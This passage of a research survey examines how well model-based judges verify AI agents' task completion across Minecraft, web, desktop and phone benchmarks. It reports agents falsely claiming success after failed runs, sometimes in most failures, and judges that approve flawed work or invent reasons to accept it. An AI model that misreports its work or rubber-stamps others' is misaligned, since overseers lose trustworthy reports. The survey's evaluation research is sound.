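MineCLIP, a model trained on Minecraft videos that measures how well a clip fits a written description, was the first widely used automatic judge for open-ended Minecraft tasks. *MineDojo* (2022), which introduced it, compared its yes-or-no judgments with human labels on 100 successful and 100 failed runs and found high agreement. Agreement was less consistent on more complex goals such as building a farm, a house or a swimming pool.

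MineCLIP did much worse in a later test in *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a Minecraft benchmark with thousands of tasks. The version published in 2025 introduced its own judge, AutoEval. GPT-4o first writes scoring criteria for the task, then looks at one frame in every 30 and scores the run from 0 to 1 on each of six dimensions, including task progress, efficiency and creativity.

Twenty expert players watched pairs of runs on the same task and decided which was better. The researchers kept 236 pairs with a clear winner and measured how well each judge picked it.

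| Kind of task | MineCLIP, F1 | AutoEval with GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 11 | 100 |
| Building | 45 | 85 |
| Crafting | 44 | 62 |
| Mining | 73 | 73 |
| Exploration | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 34.6 | 84.0 |

If each run in a pair is equally likely to be the better one, guessing gives an F1 of about 50. AutoEval did not do much better than guessing on crafting, where success may depend on small details in a menu. Two smaller open models did better on crafting with the same method, scoring 73 and 80. The number of pairs per category isn't given, but with 236 in total, some of these scores must be based on a few dozen pairs at most.

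Zheng and colleagues summarise the results as 91.5% alignment with human ratings. That number is the average F1 over the six dimensions, raised by high scores for creativity (100) and control of actions (96). The F1 for task progress, the dimension closest to completion, is 84.0.

Both numbers measure how well a judge picks the better of two runs, not how often it correctly decides whether a run is complete. A judge can pick the better run even if it would wrongly call both complete. The researchers also removed pairs that the players had marked as ties or as "both are bad", and the "both are bad" pairs contain the kind of run that a completion judge has to reject.

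In a separate test, players scored single runs. AutoEval's scores for task progress had a correlation of 0.78 with the players' scores, close to the 0.83 between players. This is a good result for ranking runs, but a judge that was consistently too generous could have the same correlation, so the correlation doesn't rule out frequent false acceptances.

#### Adventure games

The highest agreement comes from *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 short adventure games. Its judge, which runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, takes over the game where the agent stopped and checks for milestones that people defined in advance for each game. In a detective game, for example, it opens the notebook and counts the suspects the agent has found.

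The judge's result matched a human's in 282 of 300 cases, or 94%. It was right in all 54 cases from the six games that display a numerical score, such as a character's affection for the player, and in 228 of 246 cases (93%) from the other games. At least 10 of the 18 errors came from five games in which it had to count collected items or hidden objects, although it made no errors in several similar games.

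These cases cover the possible levels of progress fairly evenly, while real agents often stop early, so the error rate in normal use could differ. The published results also don't separate overcounts from undercounts. In 11 of the games, the judge checks milestones in order and stops at the first one it finds unmet. Wrongly rejecting an early milestone would leave all later progress uncounted, while wrongly accepting any milestone would add at least one to the count.

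*ROAM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 250 tasks in simulated environments and automatically checks separate conditions. People reviewed 200 runs for two of these conditions. Excluding a few runs they couldn't rate, they agreed with the automatic checks 97.4% of the time on one condition and 93.3% on the other. Each condition is narrower than whether the whole task is done, so these figures don't measure how accurately a model judges whether a task is complete.

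## Why judges accept runs that are only partly done

On websites and desktops, most judges accepted failed runs more often than they rejected successful ones, and the failures they accepted were mostly unfinished tasks. Sun and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong verdicts in OSReward by type, then had people check the results. They found that two-thirds of all errors were acceptances of incomplete tasks and about three-quarters were false acceptances of any kind, so nearly nine in ten false acceptances involved an unfinished task. In the rest, the agent had done the wrong thing in a plausible way, or had made a mistake that didn't show in the final screens or its closing text.

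This doesn't prove that unfinished tasks are unusually hard to recognise. Most of the failed runs in OSReward contained planning errors, which include stopping too early, so judges had many more chances to accept an unfinished run than one with a misread number. Among the hard failures, judges caught planning errors more often than perception errors.

### Agreement bias

Andrade and colleagues use the term "agreement bias" for the tendency of multimodal models, which read both text and images, to approve the agent behaviour they are shown even when it is flawed. The term refers only to this pattern in the verdicts, not to any cause.

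The judges assessed about 1,300 runs from two benchmarks. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted the VisualWebArena tasks and succeeded 47% of the time. UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate screens, attempted the OSWorld tasks and succeeded 22% of the time. Each judge received the full run as screenshots and actions and chose between success, partial success and failure. Partial success counted as failure. The reference labels came from the benchmarks' scripted checks.

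| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected (true-negative rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 86% | 78% |

All 14 tested combinations of model and reasoning setting were less accurate on failures than on successes. Before any remedy, the true-negative rate, which is the share of failures a judge rejects, ranged from 34% to 78%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 47% of the failures on VisualWebArena and 63% on OSWorld, and its overall figures match the simple average of its results on the two benchmarks.

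Andrade and colleagues also report a statistic called bias, which is the success rate based on the judge's verdicts minus the rate based on the reference labels. It was 41 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Lite and 8 for GPT-5.

A positive value isn't always a sign of leniency. If a judge makes errors at the same rate e on successes and failures, and a share s of the runs succeeded, its bias is

(1 − s)·e − s·e = e·(1 − 2s)

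An even-handed judge's bias is above zero whenever fewer than half of the runs succeeded. With an error rate of 20% and a success rate of about 34.5%, the average of the two benchmarks, the bias would be about 6 points. Directly comparing the judge's error rates on successful and failed runs avoids this problem.

#### How much the scripted checks could explain

Overly strict checks may account for some of this apparent leniency. If 15% of the runs that failed the checks had really succeeded, and each judge accepted these runs at its usual rate for successes, GPT-5 would have accepted only about 11% of the real failures, slightly less than the 14% of successes it rejected. Gemini 2.5 Lite would still have accepted about 61%. The 15% figure is the share implied by the error rates of the original web checks in AgentRewardBench.

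The true share of mislabelled runs is probably lower, because the researchers had repaired VisualWebArena's checks. Some checks also passed runs that should have failed. In one, the agent bought the first search result without confirming that it was the cheapest, so a judge that accepted the run was scored as correct. The evidence of leniency is strong for the weaker judges and much less certain for GPT-5.

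#### Answer options and repeated votes

Offering "partial success" as a third option can help a judge reject failures. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 47% of failures with that option and 36% when it could choose only success or failure. It accepted 90% of successes either way, so the middle option gave it a way to mark unfinished runs without making it stricter on finished ones. On OSWorld, the difference was only two points.

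Taking a majority vote of eight verdicts helped little, rejecting 48% of failed VisualWebArena runs compared with 47% for a single verdict. A majority vote corrects a run only if most of the judge's verdicts on that run are right, and the judge often repeated the same mistake. When the researchers sampled many verdicts on these failed runs, 48% were correct.

### Self-preference and the effects of position and wording

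Agreement bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own work or that of related models. But agreement bias would make a judge lenient with all agents, not just those from its own model family.

The results from Andrade and colleagues fit agreement bias better than a preference for a model's own text. Judges from OpenAI, Qwen and Llama all leaned towards accepting runs by agents built on Gemini and UI-TARS. The judges didn't see the agents' written reasoning, so there was little text for a model to recognise as its own.

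Wang and colleagues tested self-preference more directly on their phone runs, where two of the judge models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-5-mini, had also powered agents. They measured the gap between how often each of these judges accepted failed runs by related and unrelated agents, then compared it with the gap other judges showed for the same agents. This difference-in-differences test accounts for the fact that some agents' failures are easier to spot.

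Suppose the Qwen judge accepts 30% of the Qwen agent's failures and 40% of the other agents' failures, while the other judges accept 20% of both. The Qwen judge's acceptance rate is 10 points lower for the Qwen agent's failures, and the other judges' rates are the same for both groups, so the estimate is −10 points.

In the real data, the Qwen judge's false-positive rate was 8.8 points lower on its own family's runs (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 11.6), the opposite of what self-preference would produce. GPT-5-mini's rate was 2.1 points higher on its own family's runs, but the interval ran from −3.4 to +7.8, so the data are consistent with no effect.

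The test did not find that judges were systematically lenient towards agents from their own model family, but it covers only two families and can't rule out a modest preference in GPT-5-mini. Most of the judging methods relied on screenshots, actions and screen elements, which give a judge less opportunity to favour a familiar style than pages of an agent's reasoning would.

A judge can also show a position effect, where its verdict changes when the same options or criteria are reordered, or a wording effect, where it changes when the labels are rephrased. Andrade and colleagues varied order and wording across 28 scoring templates. On average, the judge marked about 70% of runs as successes, while the scripted checks passed 57%. So no single order or wording can explain the excess, although its size did change with the number of answer options.

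### Reliance on the agent's own account

A common explanation for false acceptances is that judges believe what the agent writes about its own work. AgentRewardBench (Lù et al.) describes clear cases among the errors of a GPT-4o judge. In one office task, the agent had to apply a search filter for a particular ID. After several failed attempts, it wrote that it had succeeded, although no filter was in place. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and accepted the run.

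In another case, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. A judge that sees only the final page can't check where an item was on an earlier page, so missing evidence may explain this error just as well as misplaced trust. Lù and colleagues describe these errors but don't count them, so it's unclear from these cases how common they are.

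#### How often agents claim success after failing

False claims of success can mislead judges only as often as agents make them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents make such claims in two benchmarks where they work mainly through software calls rather than by clicking on a screen. It defines a false success as a failed run in which the agent reports that it completed the task.

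In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes, it records "success" or "fail" in a database, and automatic tests then inspect the apps' data to determine whether the task succeeded. When the tests failed, Advani labelled the run a false success if the agent had recorded "success" and an honest failure if it had recorded "fail", so no one had to interpret the agent's words.

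Advani excluded many of the collection's 8,190 runs because two of the four agent designs recorded success whenever they finished, whatever the result, and other runs stopped without recording a status. This left 1,879 failed runs with an explicit claim about the outcome, and 1,425 of them (75.8%) falsely claimed success.

That percentage depends on which runs are excluded. The two remaining designs produced 1,042 runs that ended with no status. If all of these were failures, false successes would make up about 49% of the failures. But the published counts show that these agents claimed success on 2,014 runs, and 71% of those claims were false. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, so newer agents may report their results more accurately.

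In the other benchmark, tau2-bench, newer models handle simulated customer-service conversations, and a program compares the final database with the expected one. Advani sorted the 1,730 failures by whether the agent claimed completion or admitted failure, based on a search of its closing message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot".

| Type of task | Failed runs | False successes | Honest failures | Unclear |
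|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

A person reviewed 200 of the clear cases and agreed with the phrase-based label on 91.5% of them. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering. Its reasoning often explained why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

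The telecom figure may be so low because the simulated customer in those tasks can also check and change the state of the device, which could expose a false claim before the conversation ends. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one of the three task types works this way and it differs from the others in many other respects.

#### Whether judges believe the claims

The most direct evidence comes from a small test by Advani. GPT-4o rewrote only the closing messages of 50 honest failures, so that the agent confidently reported success but its actions and their results stayed the same. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the 45 runs whose original messages had clearly admitted failure, each changed its verdict on 11 of them (24%).

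With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 39%. The test still shows that a false claim by itself can change a verdict, though both judges kept their original verdict on about three-quarters of the runs.

If reliance on the closing message were the main problem, removing the message should make judges much more accurate. Advani removed it from about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. The table gives each judge's AUROC for telling the two groups apart, where guessing scores 0.5.

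| Judge | Whole conversation | Closing message removed | All of the agent's messages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

Four of the five judges improved without the closing message, but the average gain was only 0.03, and the margin of error on each score is about 0.08 either way at this sample size. All five stayed close to chance even when they saw only the customer's requests, the agent's actions and the results, so they must have had trouble recognising failure from the actions themselves.

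Advani draws a stronger conclusion from another comparison, in which judges gave honest failures a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 higher than false successes, on a scale from 0 to 1. But an agent's admission that it couldn't finish is good evidence of failure, so judges should be more confident that those runs failed. The difference shows that judges use what the agent writes, which isn't always a mistake.

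Evidence from computer-use tasks is also mixed. Sun and colleagues attribute the judges' leniency in OSReward to the agent's written log, because removing it changed far more verdicts than changing the screenshots did. Their prompt had already warned judges that the agent might falsely claim success in the log. But judges were less accurate without the log, so it helped them more often than it misled them.

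The strongest objection to blaming the agent's account of its work is that Andrade and colleagues' judges accepted many failures without seeing the agents' reasoning. The judges apparently did see the agent's final answer as part of its last action, since one judge accepted an answer that nothing in the run supported. But many of the tasks ended in an action, such as a purchase, rather than an answer. An agent's account can cause false acceptances, but judges also accept failures without seeing one.

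#### Judges compared with trained detectors

Advani also trained simple statistical detectors to find false successes. They count words and pairs of words in a conversation, or kinds of software call in an AppWorld run, and learn which are typical of false successes. On tau2-bench tasks that were not in the training data, the detectors reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the best judge in any setting.

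The detectors had two advantages over the judges. They learned from labelled examples, while the judges received none. The labels also came partly from phrases in the closing messages. Every false success contained a phrase that claimed completion, but real successes did not have to, so a detector could use wording to help tell them apart. Advani checked whether the detector depended on such wording by removing its 30 most useful features, which barely changed its score. A detector trained without the closing messages also did well.

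A larger weakness was that the detectors' AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, close to the best judge's score, when they were moved between airline and retail tasks. They had apparently learned more about the vocabulary of one business than about failure in general.

Advani also reports that a detector found 72% of the false successes when it flagged a tenth of the runs for human review, while the best judge found 13%. These figures come from very different mixes of runs. The share of false successes in a test set equals the share flagged, times precision, divided by recall:

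- Detector: 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 = about 7% of the runs were false successes.
- Judge: 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13 = about 45% of the runs were false successes.

When 45% of the runs are false successes, flagging 10% of the runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. The comparison therefore greatly exaggerates the detector's advantage.

The AppWorld comparison has a different problem. The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.54 and the best detector 0.95, but all 200 runs in the judges' test had failed. Half were false successes and half were honest failures. The judges were asked whether the agent completed its task, so the right answer was always no, and even a perfect judge would have scored the two groups alike and had an AUROC of about 0.5. The judges' result therefore doesn't measure how well they tell success from failure. Neither does the detector's, which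 measures how well it identified the agents that would admit failure.

### Overlooked conditions in the instruction

Many accepted runs do most of what the user asked but miss one requirement. In the cereal case from AgentRewardBench, the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal according to the judge's explanation, but it had actually stopped at the cart. Andrade and colleagues describe a similar run in which the user wanted to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searched for it, opened the first result and added it to the cart. The judge accepted the run even though the agent never sorted by price or checked out.

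Wang and colleagues took the 71 failed runs that nearly every published method accepted when using Qwen2.5-VL-72B and sorted them by cause. In 27 runs, the judge missed a condition, such as "nearest" in the parking-lot task. In another 27, it accepted partial completion. The remaining 17 involved screens that looked like the goal. Two people independently classified a sample of 30 errors from both models and agreed on 29, so the categories are reasonably clear.

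These counts describe the judge's errors but don't fully explain them. A judge might fail to understand the condition, forget it while reading a long run, or notice that it was unmet and accept the run anyway. Models usually seem to understand the condition. Andrade and colleagues found that models could describe sensible requirements for a task before seeing the run. The researchers' method, self-grounded verification, relies on this ability.

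Forgetting requirements is probably not the main cause, because a written list of them helped only slightly with rejecting failures. With specific criteria for the VisualWebArena tasks, in a prompt adapted from Pan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 53% of failed runs, up from 47%. It also accepted fewer successful runs, 83% instead of 90%.

Advani gave three judges the full task specification from tau2-bench, including the actions the agent was expected to take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o from 0.488 to 0.529, while Llama 3.3 70B did not improve. Giving a judge the requirements is evidently not enough if it doesn't compare each one with what happened.

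Whether some of these verdicts are errors also depends on how one reads the instruction. People can reasonably disagree about whether an agent should stop before it pays, and accepting a full cart may fit the more cautious reading. This doesn't excuse the cereal verdict, which included the claim that a purchase had occurred.

### Screens that resemble the goal

A failed run can end on a screen that looks almost the same as a successful one. In the grid task, the product page had the right layout but showed the wrong product. Wang and colleagues call this a surface match, in which the judge relies on visual similarity without checking the details. It was the only cause of false acceptance that stood out in both models they studied, accounting for 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 71 shared false acceptances and 8 of GPT-5-mini's 18.

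The right information can also be on the screen without the agent using it. Lù and colleagues describe a task that asked for the driving time between an animal shelter in Pittsburgh and a nearby park. The agent found the route, and the time appeared on the map, but the agent reported the task as impossible instead of answering. The judge correctly noted that the time was visible and accepted the run, even though the user had received no answer.

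Weak vision probably contributes to such errors. After applying their remedy, Andrade and colleagues found that the remaining mistakes often came from the models' difficulty in combining visual information with text. This fits OSReward's finding that judges have particular trouble with failures they must read the screen to detect.

Resemblance can't be the whole explanation either, because judges also did poorly on the conversations in tau2-bench, which have no screenshots. Annotators disagreed over OSReward's hard subset, which shows that some failed runs are difficult for people to judge too. When a judge accepts one of these runs, it may be because the evidence is unclear rather than because the judge is especially inclined to approve.

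### Long action sequences read as progress

Judges may mistake a run with many varied actions for a productive one, even if it changes nothing. Advani argues that this happened on AppWorld, where judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to apps. The false successes often consisted of repeated requests to read data, such as payment histories or liked songs, followed by a claim that the task was done. Honest failures more often contained repeated attempts to change something, such as placing an order.

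One version of the prompt reminded judges that reading data can't complete a task that requires a change. With this reminder, GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.394 to 0.537, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.368 to 0.274. Every run in the test had failed, so these results don't measure whether either judge became better at recognising success.

The lengths of the runs don't fit the explanation neatly. On the hardest AppWorld tasks, false successes were longer than honest failures, averaging 51 calls compared with 34, but on the easiest they were shorter, at 23 compared with 37. Advani did not vary the length of any run while keeping its outcome the same, which would be the clearest test of whether length itself persuades a judge.

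Computer-use data offer only indirect support. Failed runs in OSReward were much longer than successful ones, and judges made more false acceptances on long OSWorld runs. A simpler explanation for both findings is that a long run has more places where a mistake can go unnoticed, especially by a judge that sees only the last few screenshots.

Length alone doesn't seem to persuade the best judges. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 89% of OSReward's failed runs, even though the runs were long. A long run is probably more convincing when its ending makes it look as though the agent finished.

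### Training that rewards agreeable answers

Andrade and colleagues suggest that agreement bias may come partly from how companies train language models. Developers often use human ratings to teach a model which answers people prefer. If raters tend to like agreement, the model may learn to approve when it should judge accurately. The researchers also suggest that models learn facts in a form they can't always retrieve when a question presents the information differently. A judge might then have learned what a finished task requires but fail to use that knowledge when it evaluates a plausible run.

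In some of their explanations, the judges constructed reasons to approve flawed runs. Turning on reasoning did not reliably prevent this. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's true-negative rate from 55% to 64%, but Qwen3-235B's only from 51% to 53%.

The researchers did not test either suggestion. The one about human ratings assumes that if a model has learned to agree with its user, it will also approve the work of a separate agent. It may not, particularly when the user asks it to look for failures. Models from the same company can also err in opposite directions. On OSReward, GPT-4o accepted many failures, whereas GPT-5.2 mainly erred by rejecting successes.

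A proper test would compare how one model judges the same runs before and after training on human ratings. If the trained version accepted more failures without becoming better at recognising successes, the training would be a likely cause. A higher acceptance rate alone would not show this, because the model may have become better at reading screens and so accepted more runs that succeeded.

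## How screenshots and written logs change accuracy

Three research teams added or removed one input at a time to test how a judge's accuracy depends on screenshots, text descriptions of the screen, and the log of what the agent did and wrote. Extra screenshots made almost no difference in one test but raised accuracy by up to seven points in another. Differences in the log probably explain much of this gap, because screenshots add less when the agent has already described each screen in writing.

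### With and without a view of the final page

Lù and colleagues ran their test on AgentRewardBench, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge always received the agent's actions and reasoning. The researchers added the final screenshot, the final accessibility tree, both or neither.

| View of the final page | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate (calculated) | Accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
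| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 16% | 83% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 20% | 82% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 18% | 82% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 17% | 80% |

Without a view of the page, the judge accepted 74% of the successful runs and was right about roughly 80% of all runs. Adding a view of the page raised its accuracy by only about two points, so the log must have contained most of the information it used.

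Judges accepted more runs, both successful and failed, when given the tree instead of the screenshot. Recall was about 3 to 8 points higher with the tree for all four models that Lù and colleagues tested with both inputs. Screenshots gave no clear advantage even on the image-based tasks of VisualWebArena, where GPT-4o mini's precision was 57.4% with the screenshot and 57.9% with the tree.

Precision was 2.4 points lower with both inputs than with the screenshot alone. Lù and colleagues conclude that extra information distracts the judge, but the evidence for this is thin. The difference comes from one small model, and the margin of error on each precision figure is about five points. Recall was higher with both inputs, and the F1 scores, 70.6% and 70.8%, are practically the same.

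### Removing the log and changing the screenshots

OSReward usually gives a judge the final five screenshots and the full log. Sun and colleagues varied this input for twelve judges and measured how many verdicts changed and how accuracy changed.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different screenshots (last three, or the first and last two) | Less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
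| Agent's thoughts removed, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Thoughts and actions both removed | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Same input, judge re-run with random sampling | Little change | 6–9% |

They also varied the number of final screenshots given to five judges from 1 to 16. Each judge's accuracy changed by two or three points, with no trend. A red circle marking where the agent had clicked did not improve accuracy either.

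Changing the screenshots altered no more verdicts than re-running the judge with random sampling. These changes cancel out in the average accuracy, but they matter when each verdict is used as a training label. If two judges have the same accuracy but disagree on 6% of runs, each is right on half of those runs and wrong on the other half.

Removing the log had a much larger effect, and on web tasks the accuracy loss was several times the average. Sun and colleagues explain that the text an agent types shows its intentions in a way that the last few screenshots can't. Web agents in OSReward also return answers through their final "stop" action, so removing the actions removes the answer too, which probably adds to the loss. The judging instructions require an explicit answer when the user asks for one, so a judge that can't see it has little basis for accepting the run.

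The log is also more useful in this test because the screenshots never show the effect of the agent's last action. Each screenshot shows the screen before an action, according to *VeriCUA*, in which a different team of Sun and colleagues reused the OSReward runs. The omission matters little if the agent's last step is only to declare that it has finished, but it can hide the result if the run ends with a click that changes something.

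In *RiOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark of risky behaviour by computer-use agents, adding screenshots rarely made a substantial difference to the judge's verdicts. The exceptions were tasks in office software and tasks involving accounts, where the judge needed to see what the agent was clicking or typing. These verdicts concern risk, so they are only indirect evidence about task completion.

### One screenshot or the whole phone run

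Wang and colleagues found a clearer benefit from screenshots in MobileJudgeBench. They compared two versions of a simple judge, both of which received the list of the agent's actions but not its reasoning. One version received only the final screenshot, and the other received up to 48, spaced evenly through the run. Only 1.3% of runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the second version nearly always received all of them.

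| Model | Accuracy, 1 → 48 screenshots | Successes rejected | Failures accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 83.8% → 90.8% | 18% → 5% | 14% → 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.5% → 90.9% | 12% → 4% | 17% → 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% → 86.0% | 20% → 14% | 19% → 14% |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.7% → 84.9% | 12% → 7% | 23% → 25% |

Wang and colleagues report that showing judges more of the run produced a gain of 2.4 to 7.0 points, although the rounded figures for GLM-4.6V differ by only 2.2. Most of the gain came from recognising real successes. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much better at rejecting failures, so the extra evidence does not reliably fix false acceptances.

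A judge may get most of the benefit of screenshots without seeing all of them. GPT-5-mini reached 89.6% with eight evenly spaced screenshots, a gain of 5.8 points, compared with a gain of 7.0 points with 48.

Readable screenshots matter as well. Wang and colleagues kept the total number of pixels fixed and divided them among more and more images.

| Screenshots and size | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5-mini |
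|---|---|---|
| 3 at full size | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| 12 at 1/4 of the pixels | 86.7% | 90.3% |
| 48 at 1/16 of the pixels | 85.7% | 90.8% |
| 192 at 1/64 of the pixels | 82.5% | 86.7% |

Accuracy was highest with 12 or 48 screenshots. The smaller images almost certainly caused the drop at 192, because very few runs had more than 48 screenshots.

Other inputs added less. Adding a text list of the elements on each screen to three full-size screenshots changed accuracy by 0.4 points or less. Adding the agent's reasoning instead raised GPT-5-mini from 87.3% to 88.9% but left Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 84.0%. With both additions, GPT-5-mini reached 90.1%, close to its accuracy with 48 small screenshots and no added text, so for this model at least, text could replace many of the images.

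### Last-frame anchoring

The gain in recall fits an error that Wang and colleagues call last-frame anchoring, in which the judge relies too heavily on the final screenshot and misses proof of completion from earlier in the run. This is why judges rejected the phone run described above, in which the agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen.

Last-frame anchoring caused 12 of GPT-5-mini's 30 shared false rejections, more than any other cause, but only one of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's seven.

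Some judges make this error because they never receive the earlier screens. Two of the five methods in the analysis saw only the final screenshot. But at least four methods made each shared error, so at least two methods with access to earlier screens also failed on each of these runs. Judges can therefore fail to use evidence they are given. To address this, the simple judge's instructions state that a task may be complete before the final step and that later actions don't matter unless they undo the result.

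Desktop programs create the same problem when one window covers another. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that span several applications, compared its judge with two human annotators on 518 intermediate checkpoints and found high agreement (kappa of 0.87). Some false rejections occurred when the agent reached the required state but then minimised or switched the window. The judge also wrongly accepted some checkpoints when the history made an action look successful but another window hid the actual state.

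Earlier screenshots can also mislead a judge. If an agent selects the right setting and later changes it by accident, an earlier screenshot will still show the right setting. A judge has to find evidence that the task was completed and then check that no later step undid it.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The three tests differ in several ways that affect how much a screenshot can add.

| Test | Text the judge always had | Screenshots compared | Runs |
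|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | Actions and reasoning | Final one or none | Web |
| OSReward | Actions and reasoning | Last 1 to 16 | Web, desktop and phone, up to 100 steps |
| MobileJudgeBench | Actions only | Final one or up to 48 across the run | Phone, mostly under 50 screenshots |

The most important difference between the tests is probably whether the judge saw the agent's reasoning. An agent often writes down what it sees before acting, so its reasoning roughly describes screens the judge doesn't receive. The judge had this reasoning in both tests where screenshots mattered little, but not in the one where they mattered more.

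Wang and colleagues' other results support this explanation. Their AgentRewardBench method adds a list of screen elements and a step summary to the last screenshot. It was 3 to 7 points more accurate than the simple judge with one screenshot when using Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.6V or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but no better with GPT-5-mini. The element list probably isn't the reason, because another method that added only such a list to the last screenshot did no better than the simple judge. The step summary is a more likely cause, though the methods also use different prompts, which may contribute.

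Which screenshots the judge sees also matters. Sun and colleagues added screenshots from the end of each run, whereas Wang and colleagues added them from the whole run. The last five screenshots cover almost half of a 12-step run but only 5% of a 100-step run. Increasing the number from 5 to 16 still leaves out most of a long run, so seeing the middle may still help judges despite the flat result in OSReward.

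The platform could also matter. A phone usually shows one app at a time, so evidence disappears as soon as the agent leaves that app, while a desktop can show several windows at once. None of these tests varied both the log and the screenshot spacing on the same runs. Varying both on phone and desktop tasks would show how much each factor contributes.

### Useful evidence and false claims in the same log

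A log can contain the only record of an answer or a typed command, but it can also contain the agent's false claim that it has finished. The published figures from OSReward give a rough idea of both effects. Let w be the percentage of verdicts that became wrong when Sun and colleagues removed the log, and c the percentage that became right. The total number of changes and the fall in accuracy give two equations:

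w + c = 22.7 and w − c = 7.2

About 15% of verdicts changed from right to wrong, and about 8% changed from wrong to right. The agent's account had probably misled the judge in some of the corrected cases. Others may be failed runs that the judge rejected by default when it had less evidence.

By the same calculation, removing only the agent's thoughts changed about 6.7% of verdicts from right to wrong and 4.9% from wrong to right. The thoughts therefore hurt accuracy almost as often as they helped it, while the actions had a much larger net benefit.

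These averages don't establish whether the log causes the judges' leniency, as Sun and colleagues believe, because they don't show whether removing it reduces false acceptances in particular. A judge could depend heavily on the log and still make false acceptances and false rejections equally often.

Their example cases show why no single input is enough:

- An agent claimed to have completed a task that required the command "git status". The command never appeared and there was no visible output, so a judge had to compare the claim with the record.
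- An agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file. The result was zero even though the source data were not, which a judge could notice only by reading the numbers on the screen.
- An agent repeatedly failed to insert an image in a drawing program and then saved the document successfully. A judge that concentrated on the final save could miss the earlier errors.

One compromise is to keep the actions and remove the reasoning, as Wang and colleagues do by default. In OSReward, this lowered scores by 1.8 points on average, which might be acceptable if it prevented enough false acceptances. The judge still sees the agent's final answer, which counts as an action and may be unreliable. The actions also show only what the agent tried to do, and a click, for example, may have missed its target. Sun and colleagues keep the full text and warn the judge about both problems.

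### Ways of choosing screenshots

Giving the judge only the last few screenshots is simple and takes little compute, and it works well when the final screen shows the result. Sun and colleagues found that each of their five judges performed about as well as it could with five to nine screenshots. The method is weakest when the evidence appears early in a long run.

Evenly spaced screenshots cover the whole run but could miss a brief event, such as a confirmation message. Wang and colleagues built an alternative that favours screenshots around informative actions, such as typing text or switching apps. With a limit of eight screenshots, which 62% of runs exceeded, accuracy was 89.6% with even spacing and 89.3% with the alternative. The verdicts differed on 57 runs, with even spacing right on 30 and the alternative on 27. Even spacing seems good enough for phone runs of this length.

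WebJudge instead keeps the screenshots that a model rates as relevant to the task. It was less accurate than the simple judge on the phone runs. With GPT-5-mini, the published precision and accuracy imply that WebJudge accepted about 8% of the failures and rejected about 16% of the successes, compared with 14% and 5% for the simple judge. Someone filtering training data might still prefer WebJudge because it accepts fewer failures. The two judges' instructions also differ, so the choice of screenshots may not be what made WebJudge stricter.

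Choosing screenshots by a single relevance score can still leave out an important one. In a task to find a flight and report a seat price, many screenshots of the flight search might score highly and displace the one that shows the seat. The Universal Verifier from Rosset and colleagues avoids this by ranking screenshots separately for each criterion.

A judge that must confirm each requirement separately can reject successful runs even if it is rarely wrong about any one requirement. Suppose it correctly recognises each of four completed requirements 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will accept 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the successful runs. One of the phone methods similarly looks for each sub-goal in a moving window of screenshots. With GPT-5-mini, its precision was 92.3% but its recall was only 63.8%.

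A judge can also look up evidence as needed. The judge in *VeriCUA* searches the recorded accessibility trees, which Sun and colleagues first shorten to one line per screen element. Each read returns at most 150 lines, and a search across the run returns the first match in each of up to 12 steps. This keeps the input short, but finding the evidence depends on the judge choosing the right search terms.

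### Judging from video without a log

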